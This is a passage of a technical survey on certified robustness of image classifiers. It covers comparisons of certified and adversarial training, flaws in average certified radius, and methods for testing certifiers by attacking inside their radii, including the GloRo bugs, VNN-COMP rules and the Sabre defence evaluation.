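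### Certified training against adversarial training

Researchers have argued for several years about whether certified training loses more robustness than it proves. *Certified defences hurt generalisation*, a 2022 workshop abstract, reported that certified defences had worse accuracy, robustness and fairness than empirical ones. It suggested two causes: the large number of constraints that the proofs relax, and adversarial changes that point in the same direction as the signal the classifier needs. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) found that certified training had higher clean and robust error than empirical training in most tasks across three image datasets, for both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets.

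Later results clearly support the claim about clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the EDAC network in *CTBENCH* classifies 78.95% of unchanged images correctly, while the MTL-IBP network classifies 54.28% correctly.

The claim about robustness holds at small budgets but is less secure at large ones. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training with PGD has 72.41% accuracy under attack, almost five points above the best certified method. On MNIST at 0.3, all six certified methods beat PGD training, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 two of them do, by less than 0.2 points. None of the six beats EDAC in any of the benchmark's five settings.

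The narrow win at 8/255 may be due more to a poor baseline than to certified training. De Palma trained the same type of seven-layer network with PGD and measured an attack accuracy of 41.62%, compared with 35.93% for the PGD network in *CTBENCH*. The two had nearly the same clean accuracy. De Palma trained for 30 epochs and *CTBENCH* for 240, which may explain the difference because adversarial training can overfit in long runs. Every certified network in the benchmark has lower attack accuracy at 8/255 than De Palma's PGD network.

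On MNIST at 0.3, the figures prove that the TAPS network is more robust than the PGD network on these test images, whatever attacks anyone invents later. The TAPS network's certified accuracy of 93.95% is a minimum for its true robust accuracy, while the PGD network's attack accuracy of 93.83% is a maximum for its own. The proven margin is only 12 images in 10,000. The figures don't prove EDAC's lead over MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The MTL-IBP network's true robust accuracy lies between 64.41% and 67.69%, but the EDAC network's could be anywhere from about zero to 72.42%. EDAC's lead is probably real, because AutoAttack is strong.

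These comparisons may also understate how well certified training can resist attacks, because researchers usually tune it for certified accuracy. De Palma, Durand and colleagues tuned it for attack accuracy instead in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024). One of their methods, Exp-IBP, has a coefficient that moves training gradually from attacks alone to interval bounds alone. On CIFAR-10 at 24/255, Exp-IBP with single-step attacks did better than adversarial training with five PGD steps. With shallower networks and longer training, interval bounds alone beat ten-step PGD at large budgets. They also found that certified networks from earlier papers had lower attack accuracy than their own, which suggests that tuning for certificates reduced attack accuracy, a loss that certified accuracy doesn't measure.

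*CTBENCH* also points out that an appendix to the 2023 comparison has results that conflict with its main claims and favour interval-bound training, though its training schedules were inconsistent. The 2022 claim about robustness was therefore too general, even if it still describes most networks at small perturbation budgets. *CTBENCH* doesn't measure fairness, so it doesn't test that part of the 2022 claim.

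De Palma's 2026 paper is the most recent of these comparisons. It uses distillation, in which a "student" network, here produced by certified training, learns to imitate a "teacher" produced by adversarial training. The teachers have higher AutoAttack accuracy in all four settings, by 1.9 to 7.5 points. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 the gap is 2.6 points, but the student's certified accuracy on the first 500 images is 64.4%, compared with 1.2% for the teacher. A user who needs proofs may accept the lower AutoAttack accuracy in return for the higher certified accuracy, but needs both figures to decide.

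### Whether attack accuracy changes the ranking

When the comparison includes adversarially trained networks, attack accuracy gives a very different ranking from certified accuracy. In all five *CTBENCH* settings, these networks come last by certified accuracy, but one of them comes first by attack accuracy.

For the six certified methods alone, the two measures agree far better, giving the same order in three settings. On MNIST at 0.3, CROWN-IBP ranks joint second by certified accuracy but last by attack accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, switching to attack accuracy moves SABR ahead of MTL-IBP into first place and IBP from third to fifth. Most of these changes in rank are too small to mean much. The top five certified accuracies at 8/255 are within 0.3 points of each other, while training the same method from three random starts gives standard deviations of up to 0.62 points.

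Attack accuracy can show an improvement that certified accuracy doesn't. De Palma added distillation to SABR and trained each version four times on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Mean attack accuracy rose from 68.25% to 70.09%, with confidence intervals that don't overlap. Mean certified accuracy rose from 63.54% to 64.33%, but those intervals overlap, so the result would be inconclusive from certified accuracy alone. The share of images that survived the attack but weren't certified grew from 4.7% to 5.8%, which accounts for more than half of the gain in attack accuracy. Some of these images may be robust even though the verifier couldn't prove it, and others may be vulnerable to a stronger attack.

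### Changing the figure without changing the network

The choice of test images can change certified accuracy by several points. De Palma's TinyImageNet student, whose 32.6% on the first 500 images exceeded its AutoAttack accuracy, has a certified accuracy of 27.88% on all 10,000. On ImageNet64, a version of ImageNet with smaller pictures, the student's certified accuracy is 5.6% on the first 500 images and 13.96% on the full set. The standard error for 500 random images would be about 1.5 points, so the 8.4-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the first 500 ImageNet64 images are evidently harder than average.

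Measuring attack accuracy and certified accuracy on different sets of images also distorts the undecided band. The ImageNet64 student has an AutoAttack accuracy of 17.87% on the full set. Subtracting its certified accuracy on 500 images gives a band of 12.3 points instead of the correct 3.9. Evaluators who can't verify every image should draw a random sample and report attack accuracy on the same sample.

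The verifier's time limit also affects certified accuracy. De Palma allowed 600 seconds per image, *CTBENCH* 1,000, and an earlier paper by De Palma and others 1,800. On the same computer, a longer limit can only turn undecided images into proved or broken ones, so it never lowers certified accuracy. Tables of published results usually omit these differences, even when the margins are tiny. De Palma's CIFAR-10 network leads the MTL-IBP network from *CTBENCH* by 64.60% to 64.41%, or 19 images in 10,000. De Palma's network had the shorter limit, so extra time doesn't explain its lead, but a reader couldn't have ruled that out if the limits had been reversed. Reporting the limit, and how many images reached it without an answer, would make such cases easy to judge.

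Certified accuracy depends on ε, and so does the ranking of methods. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) lists certified accuracy at many ℓ2 budgets for smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10. The rows below are for three training methods with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5. The first method adds random noise to the training images, the second, CAT-RS, is a more elaborate method from earlier work, and the third is Sun and colleagues' own.

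| Training method | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2.0 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0% | 0.562 |
| CAT-RS | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 0% | 0.757 |
| Sun and colleagues | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% | 0% | 0.760 |

Each of the three methods is ahead at some budget, so reporting a single ε can determine which one looks best, whether or not that was intended. All three score zero at ε = 2.0 because the certificate can't reach that radius. With the usual 100,000 noise samples per image, the largest radius it can certify is about 3.8σ, or 1.9 at σ = 0.5, even if every vote is correct. The zeros therefore don't show that the classifiers fail at 2.0, and only an attack could show how many of the correctly classified images are broken there.

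### Average certified radius

The last column of that table is a common way to avoid choosing an ε. The average certified radius is the mean radius over all n test inputs, with zero for every input that the classifier gets wrong:

ACR = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ · 1[input i classified correctly].

Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using average certified radius to evaluate randomised smoothing. They surveyed 13 papers from leading conferences and found that seven claimed the best results based on this average without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

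Their main objection is that a few very large radii can keep the average high despite any number of failures. For example, on a test set with two equally common classes, a classifier that always answers with the first is wrong on half the images. On the other half, every noisy copy is classified correctly, so the certified radius grows with the number of samples. With enough samples, the average exceeds any chosen value. A second classifier that gets every image right, with 90% of the vote each time, can never have a radius above Φ⁻¹(0.9), or about 1.28, for σ = 1.

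| Noise samples per image | Average radius, constant answer | Average radius, 90% of the vote on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice as the number of samples grows, and the constant classifier stays ahead beyond 200 samples. At 100,000 samples its average is about 1.9, compared with 1.27 for the second classifier. Certified accuracy at ε = 1 ranks them much more sensibly, with 50% for the constant classifier and 100% for the other.

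The shape of the radius formula causes the same bias in real networks. Raising an image's vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 increases its radius from 2.3σ to about 3.0σ. That adds as much to the average as raising another image's share from zero to 0.76, which turns a wrong answer into a correct and certified one. Raising a share from 0.1 to 0.4 doesn't change the average, because an image with less than half the vote adds nothing to it.

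Sun and colleagues tested whether a training method could exploit this. They discarded the hard images partway through training, drew the easy ones more often, and searched for noise that would still make the network misclassify them. Their networks had the highest average certified radius on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels tested. At σ = 0.5, the average radius was 0.760, up from 0.562 with ordinary noise training, while accuracy at ε = 0 fell from 68.7% to 59.3%.

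The networks did improve at large radii, which Sun and colleagues accept as real progress in the field. For an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, their network is a better choice than the one trained with ordinary noise, because it certifies 29.0% of the images instead of 9.4%. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at a range of radii, along with the distribution of vote shares over the test set. Both would show the loss on hard images, which is not visible in the average.

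## Attacking inside the certified radius to find code errors

A program may compute a larger radius than the theorem supports, so Jin and colleagues call the computed radius a candidate radius. An attack inside the candidate radius can reveal the difference, but rereading the proof won't, because a mistake in the code doesn't change the proof.

### The test in order

1. Run the certifier and save a record for every test input: the model's answer, the certified radius, and the norm and units of that radius. If the certifier only answers yes or no at a fixed ε, use that ε as the radius.
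2. Attack every certified input within its own radius, using the exact model that users will run, from the raw image to the final answer. The attack succeeds if it changes the model's answer.
3. Recompute the size of every change with separate code, from the two raw images, whether or not the attack succeeded. Run each successful pair through the model again.
4. Treat every success that remains as a violation, and find its cause before reporting a certified accuracy.

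Attacking at each input's certified radius tests more than attacking at the ε in the results table. If an image has a certified radius of 1.2 and the table reports ε = 0.5, an attack at 0.5 tests nothing between 0.5 and 1.2. Many errors show up only near the edge of the certified radius. For example, code that omits the √2 from the Lipschitz formula makes every radius 41% too large, but only the outer 29% of each reported radius is unsupported.

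The test should include inputs that the model misclassifies. They don't count towards certified accuracy, but the certifier still certifies that the model's prediction is constant around them, and a bug that makes one of these certificates false can also produce false certificates for correctly classified inputs. The attack must therefore try to change the model's original prediction. If it compares predictions with the true label instead, it will count a misclassified image as a success before changing any pixels.

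Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release a simple script that runs the full defence on one input. They note that developers often care more about a fast evaluation, which may need different code. An attacker can search for adversarial examples with any fast copy of the model, but an attack counts only if it succeeds on the full defence.

Some recent papers already include parts of this test. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) uses a projected-gradient attack to put an upper limit on every certified radius. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) goes further and, for 100 samples, divides the size of the smallest successful change by the certified radius. A ratio below 1 means a violation. The attack is PGD with five restarts of 100 steps each and 2,000 noise draws per step.

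Two of the 100 ratios were below 1, because the certified radii were 2.6 and 1.5 times as large as the changes the attack found. The paper attributes this to the limited number of random draws. This is plausible, since both the radius and the attack depend on sampling, but a code error that affects few inputs could produce the same result. Repeating the two cases with far more draws would help distinguish these explanations. The paper also reports an empirical soundness rate of 98%, which is too generous because the other 98 certificates were tested with only one attack. Among the 76 samples with the widest margins, the median ratio was 3.46, so a bug that tripled every radius would have gone unnoticed in at least half of them.

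### Agreeing that a violation is real

The rules of VNN-COMP, an annual competition between neural network verifiers, are a good model for confirming violations. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, when tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. They ignore the network outputs the tool reports and compute their own from the input.

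Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to exceed the input limits by a small tolerance. Two contradictory answers could therefore both count as correct, because one tool could prove that no counterexample existed within ε while another found one slightly outside it. In 2026 the organisers allowed no tolerance on the input and ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output met the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, they put the counterexample in a separate class. Such a result still earned full points, but it couldn't prove another tool wrong.

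A single evaluation can use the same rules. A change that exceeds the certified radius, even slightly, does not refute the certificate. A change within the radius that leaves the top two scores almost equal belongs in a separate category until someone has checked for rounding error.

The competition also shows that verifier errors are common. Ladner and colleagues list at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, although a wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns only 10. The counts range from one for α,β-CROWN, the winner, to 955 for Agate, which its developer describes as an early implementation. They combine false proofs with violations that a tool reported but couldn't demonstrate, so they don't show how many of the eight tools were unsound.

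### What to rule out before blaming the certifier

An attack can appear to succeed inside a certified radius even when the certificate is correct, usually because the attack and the certifier were applied to slightly different problems.

| Possible cause | How it produces a false alarm | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Different norm | The attack limits the ℓ∞ size of the change, but the certificate limits its ℓ2 size | Measure the change in the certificate's norm |
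| Clipping | The certificate covers only valid pixel values, and the attack goes outside them | Save the altered image, reload it and measure it again |
| Preprocessing | The attack crops, resizes or normalises images differently | Compare the numbers that reach the first layer |
| Training mode | Some layers behave differently in training and in use | Classify one image alone and in a batch |
| Different weights | The attack loads another saved version of the model | Compare file checksums and scores on unchanged images |
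| Wrong reference answer | The attack compares the new answer with the true label | Compare it with the model's answer on the original |
| Different hardware | Rounding changes the order of two nearly equal scores | Rerun both images in one fixed environment |
| Random answers | A smoothed classifier's vote varies between runs | Repeat both votes with fresh noise |

Confusing the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can put an attack far outside the certified radius. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a change of 8/255 to each of them has an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. An attack that makes this change does not test a certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

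A model left in training mode is easy to overlook because the program still runs normally. In this mode, batch normalisation layers rescale their values using averages over the current batch, and dropout layers switch off units at random, so the model's answer for an image can depend on the other images in the batch or on chance. A certificate usually refers to evaluation mode, in which the averages are fixed and dropout is off.

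Hardware differences have caused problems in the competition too. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that rounding differences between hardware could change the output for a counterexample, so that it no longer violated the property when the organisers reran it.

When an attack succeeds inside the certified radius, the defence may be at fault even if the certifier is correct. Users can ignore the false alarm in that case only if it comes from a mistake in the attack. If a company certifies one set of weights and deploys another, for example, the certifier has worked correctly, but users don't have the protection that the certified accuracy suggests. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) makes a related argument that verification should concern the deployed network, because a verifier can be sound in theory without covering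 every output that the network produces in its deployment environment.

### A unit error

Many image classifiers normalise their inputs by subtracting a mean from each pixel value and dividing by a standard deviation. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation is 0.25. Dividing by 0.25 multiplies every change by four, so a pixel change of 8/255 becomes 32/255 before it reaches the first layer. A certifier that works on normalised values therefore needs a budget of 32/255. If someone passes it 8/255 instead, its certificates cover pixel changes only up to

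8/255 × 0.25 = 2/255.

The certifier's calculations may be perfectly correct, but the paper then reports certified accuracy for 2/255 as if it were for 8/255.

Take an image with a margin of 0.30, and suppose that the worst change lowers the margin by 4 for each unit of normalised ℓ∞ distance. The certifier and an attacker with the full pixel budget get different results:

certifier: 0.30 − 4 × 8/255 ≈ 0.17
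attacker: 0.30 − 4 × 32/255 ≈ −0.20

The certifier approves the image, but the attacker can change its classification. Doing so takes a pixel change of at least about 4.8/255, so an attack limited to 2/255 would find nothing, while one limited to 8/255 can expose the error.

An attack exposes this error only if it measures its budget in pixels. If it reuses the certifier's normalised images and the same unscaled 8/255, it also searches only up to 2/255 in pixels. It then fails on every certified image, which seems to support the certificates. The test therefore also measures the changes made in unsuccessful attacks. If the attack was supposed to use 8/255 but its largest pixel change is 2/255, the budget is wrong.

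The sizes of the violations can help identify the cause. After finding one, an evaluator can try smaller changes to see how close to the original image violations still occur. If this unit error is the certifier's only fault, no violation can be smaller than a quarter of the claimed radius. If the smallest violations over many images are close to that limit, the standard deviation of 0.25 is a likely cause. Colour images often have a different standard deviation for each channel, so a single pixel budget becomes a different normalised budget in each channel.

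The opposite mistake is to scale the budget twice, so that the certifier checks 128/255 instead of 32/255. Certified accuracy falls, but every certificate is still true, so no attack can find a violation. Researchers are more likely to notice this error themselves because it makes their results worse.

### Three flaws in the GloRo certifier

GloRo (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) is a method for training and certifying "globally robust" networks. It uses the sharper Lipschitz bound for each pair of classes, which calculates the last layer's contribution from the distance between the two classes' rows of weights. While working on *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three ways to make GloRo's code issue false certificates. They reported two of the flaws to the developers as bugs and attributed the third to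 floating-point arithmetic. Their paper presents a replacement certifier with a machine-checked proof.

GloRo needs the operator norm of each weight matrix M, the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. It estimates this norm by power iteration, which starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv. Gradually, v turns towards the direction that M stretches most, so the ratio ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ approaches the operator norm. After each step, the code is supposed to rescale v to length 1, but it divides by ‖v‖ + 10⁻⁹ instead of ‖v‖ to avoid dividing by zero.

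The extra 10⁻⁹ makes no practical difference when ‖v‖ is near 1, but it matters when the weights are small. Tobler and colleagues give the example of a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵. Multiplying by MᵀM turns a vector of length 1 into one of length 10⁻¹⁰. Rescaling should restore the length to 1, but the code produces

10⁻¹⁰ / (10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.09.

After the next step, the vector's length is about 0.009, and it keeps shrinking. The code's final estimate of the layer's Lipschitz constant was 9.43 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁵. With one more layer in the network, the code's bound on the margin's Lipschitz constant was 1.89 × 10⁻⁵, but a safe bound must be at least 2 × 10⁻⁵. The radius is the margin divided by this bound, so the radii were about 6% too large.

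Removing the constant would not make the method fully sound, because a certificate needs an upper bound on the norm and power iteration gives a lower bound at every step, as *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* (2025) explains. The estimate can be trusted only after it has converged.

**Mishandled ties.** GloRo gives the network an extra output that means "not certified". Let j be the class with the highest score y_j, and let L_ij bound how fast the difference between the scores of classes i and j can change. The extra output should equal the largest value of y_i + ε · L_ij over all other classes i. If it exceeds y_j, a perturbation within ε might change the predicted class, so the certifier does not certify the input.

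The code should exclude only class j from this comparison, but it excludes every class whose score equals y_j. When all the scores are equal, no class remains, so the extra output becomes minus infinity and the code certifies the answer for every ε, even though the correct radius is zero. In a partial tie, such as scores of 2, 2 and 0, the code wrongly ignores the other tied class and considers only the third.

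Exact ties are probably rare on ordinary test images, so attacks that start from those images could easily miss this flaw. Tobler and colleagues searched for ties by using gradient descent to push all the network's scores towards zero. They found inputs that the code falsely certified at any ε on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (a dataset of clothing images) and CIFAR-10. An evaluator can run the same search and add the inputs it finds to the test set.

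The third flaw appears when the weights are close to the smallest numbers 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Tobler and colleagues built a network with two weights, about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ and its negative. The correct bound on the margin is about 2.35 × 10⁻³⁸, but the code computed zero. A bound of zero means the scores never change, so the code certified every output for every ε. The network had gone through 100 epochs of GloRo's own training, on data chosen to keep the weights unchanged.

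### A certified accuracy of 98.42%

Tobler and colleagues used the added constant to build a much more extreme example. They trained an MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy without robustness training. They then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. Halving a ReLU's input halves its output, so in layers without biases the doubling restores the original scores. The network's true Lipschitz constants stay essentially the same.

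In GloRo's estimates, the doubled weights in the last layer stop compensating for the halved weights in the second-to-last layer. The code applies power iteration to the second-to-last layer, and each halving of the weights divides MᵀM by four. If the layer's operator norm starts at 1, then after 15 halvings a single step shrinks a vector of length 1 to less than 10⁻⁹, and the added constant dominates the rescaling. The estimate for that layer is then far too small, and the last layer's contribution, which the code calculates without power iteration, does not offset the error.

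For this network, GloRo's code computed a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples within the same budget for 8,682 of the test points that the code had certified. An attack had therefore changed the answer on 8,682 of the 10,000 points, and the network can be robust on no more than

10,000 − 8,682 = 1,318 points, or 13.18%.

A sound certifier could not have reported a certified accuracy above this. The limit may be lower, because it allows for the possibility that some of the violations were on images the network already misclassified. If all 8,682 were on correctly classified images, at most 9,845 − 8,682 = 1,163 could be robust, or 11.63%. In either case, between 87% and 88% of the certificates were demonstrably false.

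The result should have looked suspicious even without an attack. The certified accuracy was only 0.03 percentage points below the clean accuracy, although the network had not been trained to be robust. For networks trained for certification, Tobler and colleagues give 95.7% as the best certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3, which is less than a fifth of the budget in this result.

Tobler and colleagues built this network to trigger the error, and they did not show that GloRo's published results were inflated to anything like this degree. They also trained three networks with GloRo in the normal way and compared GloRo's certified accuracy with that of their verified program.

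| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | GloRo's code | Verified program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.41% | 95.40% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.57% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.17% | 35.95% |

The largest gap is 0.22 percentage points, and it doesn't prove that any of GloRo's certificates were false, since the verified program's bounds may be slightly loose. On the MNIST network, three kinds of gradient attack, including PGD, left 97.46% of the answers unchanged. GloRo had certified 95.76% of the answers, including incorrect ones, so the totals are consistent. Tobler and colleagues conclude that GloRo's code is good enough for training, but that safety-critical systems should use a verified certifier for the final certificates.

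The rescaled network matters more to people who use models from strangers. Someone could publish such a network, and anyone who checked it with GloRo's code would get an excellent result. Testing the certifier on the networks from its original paper would not reveal the problem, so users should attack the weights they intend to run.

### The same method in privacy research

Privacy researchers use attacks in a very similar way to test code that comes with a proof. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one training example. Suppose an attacker sees a model and has to guess whether a particular example was in its training data. If the training algorithm satisfies the guarantee with parameters ε and δ, then

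(true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate < e^ε.

Here ε measures the possible loss of privacy, not the size of a change to an image. The proof gives an upper limit on ε, and an attack gives a lower one. If the lower limit is above the upper one, the proof or the code has an error.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) applied this test to the official code for Backpropagation Clipping, a method for training networks privately. The claimed privacy guarantee was ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for an MNIST model with 98.9% accuracy, 30 times better than the previous state of the art. They trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus one mislabelled image. They guessed that a model had been trained on the extra image if its loss on that image was below 2.64.

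The guess was right for 4,922 of the models that had seen the image and wrong for 174 of those that had not. To allow for chance, Tramèr and colleagues lowered the first count to 4,491 and raised the second to 274. This gives

ε > ln[(0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274] ≈ 2.79,

more than ten times the claimed value. The code had divided by the batch size once too often when calculating how much noise to add. With a batch size of 4,096, the noise was 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began correcting the code.

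Tramèr and colleagues estimate that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one GPU, would have been enough to reject the claimed ε with 99% confidence. They trained more to establish a much higher lower bound on ε and to produce a clearer graph.

Demonstrating a violation of a robustness certificate is usually easier than an audit like this one, which needs many models and a confidence interval. But both tests share a limitation. Tramèr and colleagues point out that failing to refute the guarantee with their chosen image would not have confirmed it, because the guarantee covers every possible example.

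Later work has made privacy audits more practical. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) studies audits that train only a single model, and cites bugs as a reason for the growing interest in auditing. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) argues that tests that use only inputs and outputs work poorly on modern private algorithms, which chain together many different components. It proposes grey-box audits, which also use some knowledge of the program's internals.

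### Tracing a violation to its source

Many of a certifier's internal values can be checked, especially if it uses bound propagation. After an attack finds a violating input x′, an evaluator can run x′ through the network and compare every intermediate value with the bounds the certifier computed for it. The first layer with a value outside its bounds is where the certifier went wrong.

The earlier network with one hidden unit, h = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), has a margin of h − 0.1. At the point (1, 1) with ε = 0.35, the interval for the value inside the ReLU should have a half-width of |2| × 0.35 + |−1| × 0.35 = 1.05. If the code omits the absolute values, it computes 2 × 0.35 − 1 × 0.35 = 0.35 instead. It then bounds the value by [0.65, 1.35], computes a lower bound of 0.55 on the margin, and certifies the input.

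One step of PGD lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by the full 0.35, reaching (0.65, 1.35), where the margin is −0.1, so the certificate is false. At this point, the ReLU's input is 2 × 0.65 − 1.35 = −0.05, which is outside [0.65, 1.35]. The error must therefore be in the rule for the first matrix multiplication, and the evaluator can ignore the rest of the program.

According to Ladner and colleagues, ACT, a verifier in VNN-COMP 2026, has a built-in check for unsoundness. It runs sampled inputs through the network and compares the results with its own bounds. This can expose a faulty bound even if no sampled input changes the network's answer.

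The version that takes the least compute applies no perturbation (ε = 0), so the bounds at every layer must contain the values that the unchanged input produces. Some methods need a radius slightly above zero. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* notes that CROWN, which uses linear bounds, breaks down at ε = 0, and uses radii of at least 10⁻⁴ instead.

For a Lipschitz certifier, the corresponding check compares how far each layer's output moves with how far its input moved. If the ratio exceeds the layer's claimed Lipschitz constant, that constant is too small. In GloRo's layer with a weight of 10⁻⁵, raising a positive input by 1 raises the output by 10⁻⁵, but the claimed constant is only 9.43 × 10⁻⁶. Two inputs are enough to find this error, whereas an attack on the whole network might miss radii that are only 6% too large.

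## Judging an attack that finds nothing

An evaluator attacks 1,000 certified inputs, each within its certified radius, and finds no violations. Every certificate may be true. The attack may also be too weak for this network, or a bug may stop it from working. The result looks the same in each case, so its value as evidence depends on how likely the attack was to find a violation if one existed.

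### What zero violations can rule out

Suppose the evaluator drew the 1,000 inputs at random from all those that the certifier approves, and let p be the share of certificates that the attack would refute. The chance that none of the 1,000 attacks succeeds is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰,

which drops to 5% when p is about 0.003. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the attack would refute no more than about 0.3% of the certificates. For a sample of n inputs, the limit is roughly 3/n.

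This limit leaves out false certificates that the attack can't refute. Let v be the share of all certificates that are false, and let q be the attack's power, the share of false certificates that it refutes. Then p = q · v, so

v ≤ 0.3% / q.

| Power of the attack | Limit on false certificates after zero violations in 1,000 inputs | Inputs needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% | 300 |
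| 50% | 0.6% | 600 |
| 10% | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 30% | 30,000 |

If a bug has disabled the attack, its power is zero, and even a million failed attempts set no limit at all.

Evaluators rarely know an attack's power, so they have to estimate it. An attack that finds 5 of 50 known violations has an estimated power of 10%, but the true value could plausibly be as low as 4%. If so, the limit on false certificates would be above 7% instead of 3%.

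These limits apply only to one network and inputs like those in the sample, so they provide little information about rare cases such as GloRo's mishandled ties.

### Planting adversarial examples to test the attack

Measuring an attack's power requires inputs that definitely have adversarial examples. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, describe a way to make them. They designed their test for uncertified defences, but it works on any network whose last layer is linear, which includes most standard ones. For each test image, the evaluator does the following:

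1. Keep every layer of the network except the last.
2. Draw random points well inside the ball of radius ε around the image, and others at a distance of exactly ε.
3. Train a new last layer, with only two possible answers, to separate the inner points from the outer ones. If it can't do so without error, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new network, starting from the unchanged image.

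Every outer point is now an adversarial example within the budget, so if the attack finds none, the attack is at fault. Its score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also test about as many random points as the attack would examine, to check that the task isn't too easy.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences. The attack on one of the remaining two scored only 0.04, and its code had left batch normalisation in training mode. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected this and raised the PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

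Two flawed evaluations passed the test. For one, the test was too easy, since random points succeeded more than 75% of the time. In the other, the attack tried to move the network away from its predicted label rather than the true label, so on some misclassified images it corrected the mistake. The test can't detect this flaw because its two-class network always classifies the unchanged image correctly. When an attack is used to test certificates, however, moving the network away from its predicted label is the correct goal.

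The score is a poor substitute for q in the formula above because it depends on how hard the evaluator makes the test. Training the last layer on more inner points, or moving its decision boundary closer to the outer points, leaves less room for adversarial examples. For one defence, this lowered the scores of two weak attacks, while a stronger attack still succeeded every time. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, then checking that random points succeed much less often. An attack that never reaches that success rate probably overstates robustness. It may still be useful, since four of the improved attacks that broke these defences also scored below the pass mark.

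### One line of evaluation code

A single mistake can make an attack almost powerless. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examines Sabre, an uncertified defence that filters each image before classifying it. Sabre's developers had reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time against Sabre, compared with 29% against the previous best defence. IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference, accepted the Sabre paper in 2024.

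The evaluation code replaced the filter's gradient with a rough estimate, as if the filter left the image unchanged. This is a standard technique for filters without a usable gradient, but Sabre's filter had one, and the estimate kept PGD from using it. Carlini removed the estimate by editing one line. On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, accuracy under attack then fell below 5%, and with 100 attack steps instead of seven it fell to 0%. The same correction reduced accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

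The developers then released three more versions, and Carlini broke each with a similarly small change. One version rounded every input to a few fixed levels. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD made no progress and the defence appeared 90% accurate under attack. Carlini turned the rounding off while searching for adversarial examples and back on for the final check, and accuracy dropped to 0%. Reversing the direction of the attack's steps was enough to cut the last version's accuracy to 4%.

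Carlini's *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024) identifies a warning sign in Sabre's published results, which report more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same solid grey. With ten digit classes, no classifier can then be right on more than about 10% of the images. Sabre's developers replied that the argument is sound in theory, but that no particular attack is guaranteed to find such a change. That is true, and it means the reported accuracy was so high because the attack was too weak.

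The same kind of mistake would hide violations of a certificate. A simple check is to run the same code with a budget so large that the attack must succeed, such as 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm. The 2019 guidance by Carlini and colleagues also recommends trying random noise, trying an attack that uses no gradients, and comparing single-step with multi-step attacks. Carlini points out that Sabre's evaluation omitted the first two. It included the comparison, but accuracy was higher after 100 steps of PGD than after a single-step attack, which should have alerted the developers.

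### Planting counterexamples to test the certifier

A planted adversarial example can also test a certifier directly. If the certifier approves an input that has a planted example within the radius, we know the certificate is false without running an attack. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a collection of networks for this purpose. They had to hide the examples from the quick attacks that many verifiers run first, because a successful attack stops the verifier before it reaches the code that computes proofs.

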